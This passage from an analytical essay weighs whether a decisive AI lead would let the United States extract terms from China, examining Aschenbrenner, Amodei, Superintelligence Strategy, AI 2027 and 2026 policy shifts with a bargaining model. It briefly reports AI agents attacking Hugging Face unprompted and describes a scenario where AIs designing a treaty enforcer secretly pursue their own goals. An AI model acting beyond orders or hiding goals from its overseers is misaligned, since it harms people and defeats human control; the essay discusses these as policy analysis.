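1. Precise odds from a weak measure. Suppose the leader's best model answers 90 per cent of a test's questions correctly and the rival's answers 60 per cent. The leader's model gives 1.5 times as many right answers, but the rival's makes four times as many mistakes. If an analyst treats these as ratios of military strength, with m at 1, the odds are 0.60 or 0.80. A warning sign is a value of p with two decimal places and no range, especially if it changes when someone scores the same test differently. The capability ratio looks equally precise, despite its poor record. Treating the AI ratio as the military ratio is a related mistake. In the small-lead example, the six-month lead makes the AI ratio about 2.9. Putting that straight into the formula gives odds of 0.74 and a gain of 0.14, when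 the leader should gain nothing.

2. Missing costs. The proposed terms simply equal the odds of winning, or stay the same whether or not the rival has nuclear weapons. An estimate of this kind would give the leader 0.90 in both large-lead examples, although a rival making the offers would leave it with 0.75 in one and 0.50 in the other. Using the same cost figure for disputes over very different stakes is a subtler version.

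3. An unstated bargaining setup. The estimate gives one figure for the terms without saying who makes the offers or what happens if talks fail. An analyst might defend relying on a single ultimatum by citing *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021), which reports a finding by Fey and Kenkel that the ultimatum game is a robust way to study crises. But one of the states still has to issue the ultimatum. With the large lead, the leader gets 0.75 if the rival does so and everything if the leader does. An impossible answer is another sign of the wrong setup. For the large lead over a nuclear rival, the formula for disputes in which failure means war gives the leader a share of −0.10.

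4. Future strength counted as present leverage. The capability in the estimate has a later date than the negotiation. With the large lead and odds about to reach 1, an analyst making this mistake would report a gain of 0.35 this year, when the rival would concede nothing until next year. A useful check is to ask what the leader could do with the forces it has today if the rival refused tomorrow, and whether it would rather do that than wait.

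## Reading published claims about a decisive AI lead

People who argue that the United States must win the AI race rarely explain what terms it would then get from China, or why China would accept them. Five well-known texts from 2024 and 2025 contain enough detail to compare with the model. None of them gives numerical estimates of the odds of winning a war or of its costs, so an analyst can only work out what values their conclusions would require.

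### What the lead would obtain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would bring "complete dominance". Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of its AI. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

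In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in AI, even if temporary, by securing its chip supply, scaling up quickly and restricting what its adversaries can buy. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and a share in AI's benefits as the carrot. As more countries joined, the adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition. He hopes for a result he calls an "eternal 1991".

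Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a fictional account of a race between an American company and a Chinese one. The United States and China eventually agree on a treaty enforced by a jointly designed AI system. Pruet and colleagues group it with *Situational Awareness* as a study of how even a small initial lead could become decisive.

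Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research institute, are more cautious in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The sudden appearance of a decisive weapon is only one of their five problems. Others include gradual shifts in the balance of power and amateurs gaining the ability to make weapons of mass destruction.

The authors state some of the assumptions in the table. The rest are what their conclusions require.

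| | *Situational Awareness* | *Machines of Loving Grace* | *Superintelligence Strategy* | *AI 2027* | Mitre and Predd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed lead | About two years, or months if AI improves itself very fast | A clear advantage, perhaps temporary | One state's bid for sole control | A small lead that grows | Possible but uncertain |
| Outcome | China accepts rules set by the leader | Adversaries stop competing | Rivals block the bid | A US–China treaty | No single outcome predicted |
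| War odds | Victory almost certain | Good enough that adversaries would not fight | Overwhelming if the bid succeeds | Overwhelming for a side that gets far enough ahead | Left open |
| War costs | Low, because the leader can disarm its rival | Nuclear retaliation not discussed | Sabotage costs rivals less than submission | High enough for both to prefer a treaty | Left open |
| Rival's knowledge | China sees that it has lost | Adversaries see that they are outmatched | Rivals detect the bid in time | China follows progress closely | Misjudgement is a danger |
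| Speed of the shift | A century of military progress in under a decade | Slow enough to build a coalition | Slow enough for rivals to act | Months | Sudden or gradual |
| Third powers | Democracies join the leader | Benefits win over more and more countries | States cooperate to keep dangerous AI from terrorists | Minor | Small groups may become dangerous |
| Commitment | China trusts a promise of non-interference | Adversaries trust that the benefits will continue | The threat of sabotage replaces trust | An AI system enforces the treaty | No solution assumed |

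### Whether the advantage arrives as a jump

Aschenbrenner's best evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantages were better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, all of which people could understand at the time.

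He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years is worth at least 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches the gap in 1991. A six-month lead would be worth only about five years. His claim that months could be decisive therefore depends on a different argument, that the first superintelligent systems could be decisive by themselves. They might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, or direct small swarms of drones to threaten every opposing leader.

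The comparison supports high odds of winning, but it is a poor example of leverage. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait even after the United Nations set a deadline and authorised force, so the coalition had to fight for terms that its superiority should have secured without a war. The 100-hour ground war that Aschenbrenner describes also followed more than five weeks of bombing. The coalition's trained units already had their technology, whereas a laboratory that is 20 years ahead still has to get its designs built.

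Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build the factories, and that economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year. But at 30 per cent a year, an economy would be only 1.7 times as large after two years and would take almost nine years to grow tenfold. He allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead. His case for a jump therefore depends mainly on software, and the part that depends on industrial production suggests a steadier rise.

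Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), gives a different reason to expect a large gap. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so the country in front may keep increasing its lead, even without a sudden jump. He compares a war between a country with very powerful AI and one without it to humans fighting mice. A rival that expects the lead to keep growing also has more reason to act early.

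Critics have questioned both how soon human-level AI will arrive and how a lead in AI would turn into military strength. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues that Aschenbrenner's case for human-level AI by 2027 depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States should not stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in the best models becomes military domination. He also asks which capabilities the lead covers, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should stop mattering.

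An analyst has to answer Bauschard's questions before choosing a value for p. None of the five texts gives answers that an analyst could convert into a ratio of military capability. Aschenbrenner comes closest, because he names a length of lead and a historical gap to compare it with. None of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed claimed they could predict how AI would change security.

### Whether nuclear deterrence holds

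Only Aschenbrenner argues outright that a lead would overcome nuclear weapons. He thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, while tiny drones could cross borders undetected and disable launchers. If robots multiplied industrial output, he argues, the leader could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. As a sign of what is possible, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which, he writes, defenders intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles.

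That would not be nearly good enough against nuclear weapons. If each of 300 missiles has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others, at least one gets through 95 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of retaliation under the earlier limit of 4.9 per cent, each missile's chance of getting through could be no more than about 1 in 6,000.

Thousands of interceptors per missile could reach that level in theory. If misses were independent, 13 per missile would be enough even if each interceptor missed half the time. But a decoy or a software fault could make all of them fail at once. If there were a 5 per cent chance of one fault disabling the whole system, adding interceptors could not bring the risk under the limit. Aschenbrenner's case would be stronger if he explained how the leader could rule out such shared failures without testing the system in a nuclear war.

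Amodei makes a weaker, more defensible claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He is "not totally sure" that nuclear weapons would deter a country with very powerful AI. He suggests that such a country might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also conquer through surveillance and propaganda, without ever creating a clear moment when a nuclear response would seem justified. He accepts that deterrence may still work, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

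This is a reason for a country to avoid falling behind, and Amodei uses it to argue that China must not take the lead. But the same uncertainty would not necessarily help the United States extract concessions. Suppose both governments see a 10 per cent chance that AI would let the leader escape retaliation. The trailing country has good reason to worry, since its survival may be at stake. But the leader would still face a 90 per cent chance of disaster if it attacked, so it can't credibly threaten all-out war.

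In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that adversaries would prefer the coalition's bargain to fighting "a superior foe", but he didn't discuss nuclear retaliation. The omission matters because a nuclear-armed adversary can also reject the bargain without fighting. It would then keep the status quo and forgo the coalition's benefits, so the coalition would have to rely mostly on those benefits to persuade it.

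Fearon replies most directly to Aschenbrenner. Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, he doubts that a disarming attack would work. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House in September 2025, he argues that even a state with enormous economic and conventional advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. He worries more about AI helping individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine social cohesion. If he is right, the leading state could be much richer than its rival and have a better army, yet gain little from threatening all-out war.

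### Whether the rival sees it coming

Aschenbrenner's deal depends on China believing that it won't win. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the United States makes its offer once its victory is clear, and he writes of its adversaries that "They'll know they won't win". But he also wants to hide the work that would produce that victory. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that a few hundred leading researchers will move to a secure site, and he calls for extreme vetting and constant monitoring to stop Chinese spies.

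Such secrecy protects the lead, but to bargain with that lead, the United States would eventually have to reveal enough to convince China it was real. If it did so before it was safe from attack, it would also show China how little time remained to act. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, and in a note he describes a limited window in which each side will want to disable the other's computing clusters. The deal might come too late to prevent an attack during that window.

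*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the same window but reaches the opposite conclusion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would use that window to intervene, so no state could expect to complete a bid for dominance. According to Pruet and colleagues, the threat described in that paper has two parts, since a state might use superintelligence to dominate others or might lose control of it. The risk of losing control gives a rival a motive for sabotage even if it believes the leader doesn't want to conquer anyone, because a leader that promises restraint could still have an accident.

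The argument can be put in the terms of the model. Suppose dominance would be worth 0.3 to the leader, on the scale where the disputed good is worth 1, and an attempt costs 0.1. If sabotage stops the attempt with probability s, trying is worthwhile when

(1 − s) × 0.3 > 0.1

so sabotage has to succeed more than two thirds of the time to deter the leader.

AI projects also earn money. If commercial sales cover most of the expense and the attempt costs only 0.01, sabotage has to succeed 97 per cent of the time. If successful sabotage also destroys data centres worth 0.2 to the leader, a success rate of 58 per cent is enough. That helps explain why the proposal includes strikes on data centres, but these are also the form of sabotage most likely to start a war, so threatening them is less credible. Quiet cyberattacks are safer for the rival, but the leader may repair the damage and carry on.

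Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A state can protect or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer rewards and reassurance that make attacking less attractive. He notes that some attacks, such as cyber sabotage or assassination, might stay secret, which would make threats of retaliation less effective.

Secrecy lets a rival sabotage an AI leader's data centres with less fear of punishment, but it undermines deterrence, because a leader that doesn't know the rival can reach them has no reason to hold back. The rival also has to say what would provoke it, which is hard because a bid for dominance, unlike a nuclear attack, may look like one more training run. Companies improve their models every few months, and no single improvement marks the point at which a commercial project becomes an attempt at domination.

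Published estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict differ widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and Demelash's work at the low end. Much of the risk depends on how seriously governments take AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. A government that believes the second claim will not make concessions to the AI leader or try to sabotage it.

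In *AI 2027*, China learns a great deal about the technology it faces by stealing one of the American company's models. Such a theft would make the balance easier to judge, but it would also reduce the lead. An estimate that assumes a rival is well informed because its spies are good should therefore also assume a smaller lead.

### Whether the rival would believe the winner's promises

Under the deal in *Situational Awareness*, China would have to trust the United States to keep its promise when breaking it would be easiest. Aschenbrenner cites a precedent in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and backed the arrangement with its military power. He calls this the only path that has been shown to work.

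The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor precedent for Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China. The treaty allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons, including the Soviet Union and, after it joined in 1992, China. Washington therefore never had to persuade Moscow to depend on an American promise for its survival. The treaty shows that a leading power can trade benefits for restraint from states less able to resist it. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China's position would be closer to that of a Soviet Union that had agreed never to build a bomb.

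Aschenbrenner argues that China would have no other option, but that is true only once the United States can win with acceptable losses. Until then, China can still fight or sabotage. He doubts that an arms-control agreement could hold in the meantime. The treaties of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, he argues, whereas a state that cheated on an AI limit for a few months might gain a decisive advantage. But if months of cheating would make a mutual agreement worthless, a promise by a side that is already ahead deserves at least as much suspicion.

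Amodei's offer has a further difficulty, because in *Machines of Loving Grace* he also hopes that the democracies will use superior AI to win an information war and provide channels that autocracies can't block. He imagines tools in everyone's pocket that would help dissidents around the world. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a plan in which the benefits of AI would first persuade autocracies to stop competing, and the same technology would then defeat their censorship.

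Chinese leaders can read the plan too, and they might expect to lose power if they accept the offer, even if it would make most Chinese citizens better off. The model usually measures a deal by the share of the good that each state holds, which overstates what this one is worth to those leaders. If the Chinese government believed Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference, it would find that promise more attractive than this offer.

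The strongest part of Amodei's plan is its treatment of third powers. By sharing benefits widely, the coalition could keep other states from joining its adversaries, and their neutrality can be worth more to a leader than active help. But Amodei wants the recipients to support a strategy of promoting democracy, which is a bigger commitment than neutrality and may put off some of the states whose neutrality matters most.

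Other critics doubt that anyone should trust the coalition. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or political preferences. An article in Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points out that the American president who would control this power had just invaded a sovereign country. Even a rival government that doesn't share the magazine's politics could conclude that American intentions can change a lot from one president to the next.

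Forethought, a research organisation, takes reassurance more seriously than Aschenbrenner or Amodei does. It suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build human-level AI could become a world government in practice. It therefore favours a coalition of democracies with explicitly temporary arrangements, and wants countries outside the coalition to receive major benefits and credible reassurance. Making that reassurance credible is the hard part, as Patell and Guest showed in their work on restraint.

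The treaty in *AI 2027* gives enforcement to a machine so that it doesn't depend on either government's word. If both sides could verify what the machine would do, this would remove the commitment problem. In one of the scenario's two endings, however, the American and Chinese AIs that design the enforcer secretly have goals that neither government shares, and the treaty serves those goals. Bauschard raises a similar doubt about AI leads in general, asking why the United States should expect to keep control of an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

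Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a less ambitious arrangement in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that made military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Companies would have commercial reasons to comply, including access to government contracts. The standards would make military preparations more visible, though they would not stop a leader from using its advantage. States could start before any of them had a decisive lead, which makes the arrangement more believable than a promise that the winner offers afterwards.

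### How positions changed in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei still doubted that anyone could substantially slow AI, because he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued against selling China chips, chip-making tools or data centres, because China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity and those years were likely to be critical. He thought a coalition that was ahead in AI could defend itself against autocracies and also "contain them". This position put more weight than the bargain of 2024 on denying adversaries the technology, and less on sharing its benefits. He had also become more worried that democratic governments would misuse AI themselves.

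By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking it to. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as verification allows.

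He still wants the United States to keep its lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft of models. But he now wants the lead mainly to give companies time to make AI safe, whereas in 2024 he wanted it mainly to get adversaries to accept a bargain.

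In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner considers using six months of the lead for safety work during an intelligence explosion, and regards a two-year lead as a healthy margin. If the United States starts two years ahead and stops for six months while China continues, it has 18 months left to bargain with. An estimate of leverage should therefore use the lead that remains after any planned delay, unless China slows down as well.

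Donald Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes a hostile response from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude China from AI governance. An analyst can't infer from either reaction what the governments would accept in private. But when the president of the leading country describes AI as a contest with one winner, the rival has reason to expect a larger shift in power and to fear it more.

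How Americans describe China may also affect what they can agree on with it. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argues that Amodei risks giving up political room for manoeuvre to gain material leverage. Falcucci would rather stress the dangers both countries face, and draws on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the Cold War negotiations that Amodei mentions in his essay. Those talks were between two states that could each destroy the other, so they are a good precedent for a deal between countries that both feel vulnerable, but offer little support for the idea that one side could win first and negotiate afterwards.

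The talks that the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold in September 2026 fit that precedent better than Aschenbrenner's deal. Neither side had to accept that it had lost. The plans include a channel for reporting AI incidents. If one country's AI agents attacked the other's networks without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the first country's government could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened. But a government that had ordered the attack would offer the same explanation, so the channel will help most if the two sides can also exchange technical evidence.

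The leaders also agreed that humans should keep control of military superintelligence. That could lower the risk of accidental war, but neither government can easily check what software the other's forces use. The commitment problem would remain even if both kept their word, because a weapon under human control can still change the balance of power. To reduce fear of a growing lead, the two governments would have to agree on limits that each could verify before the other pulled too far ahead.

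Better communication could increase the leader's leverage. In the earlier example of a limited operation against a nuclear rival, the leader expected to gain 0.09 when the risk of escalation was 2 per cent. If a communication channel for incidents halved that risk, the expected gain would rise to 0.20, and a rival making the offers would have to concede more to prevent the operation. China might therefore want any arrangement that made crises safer to limit such operations too.
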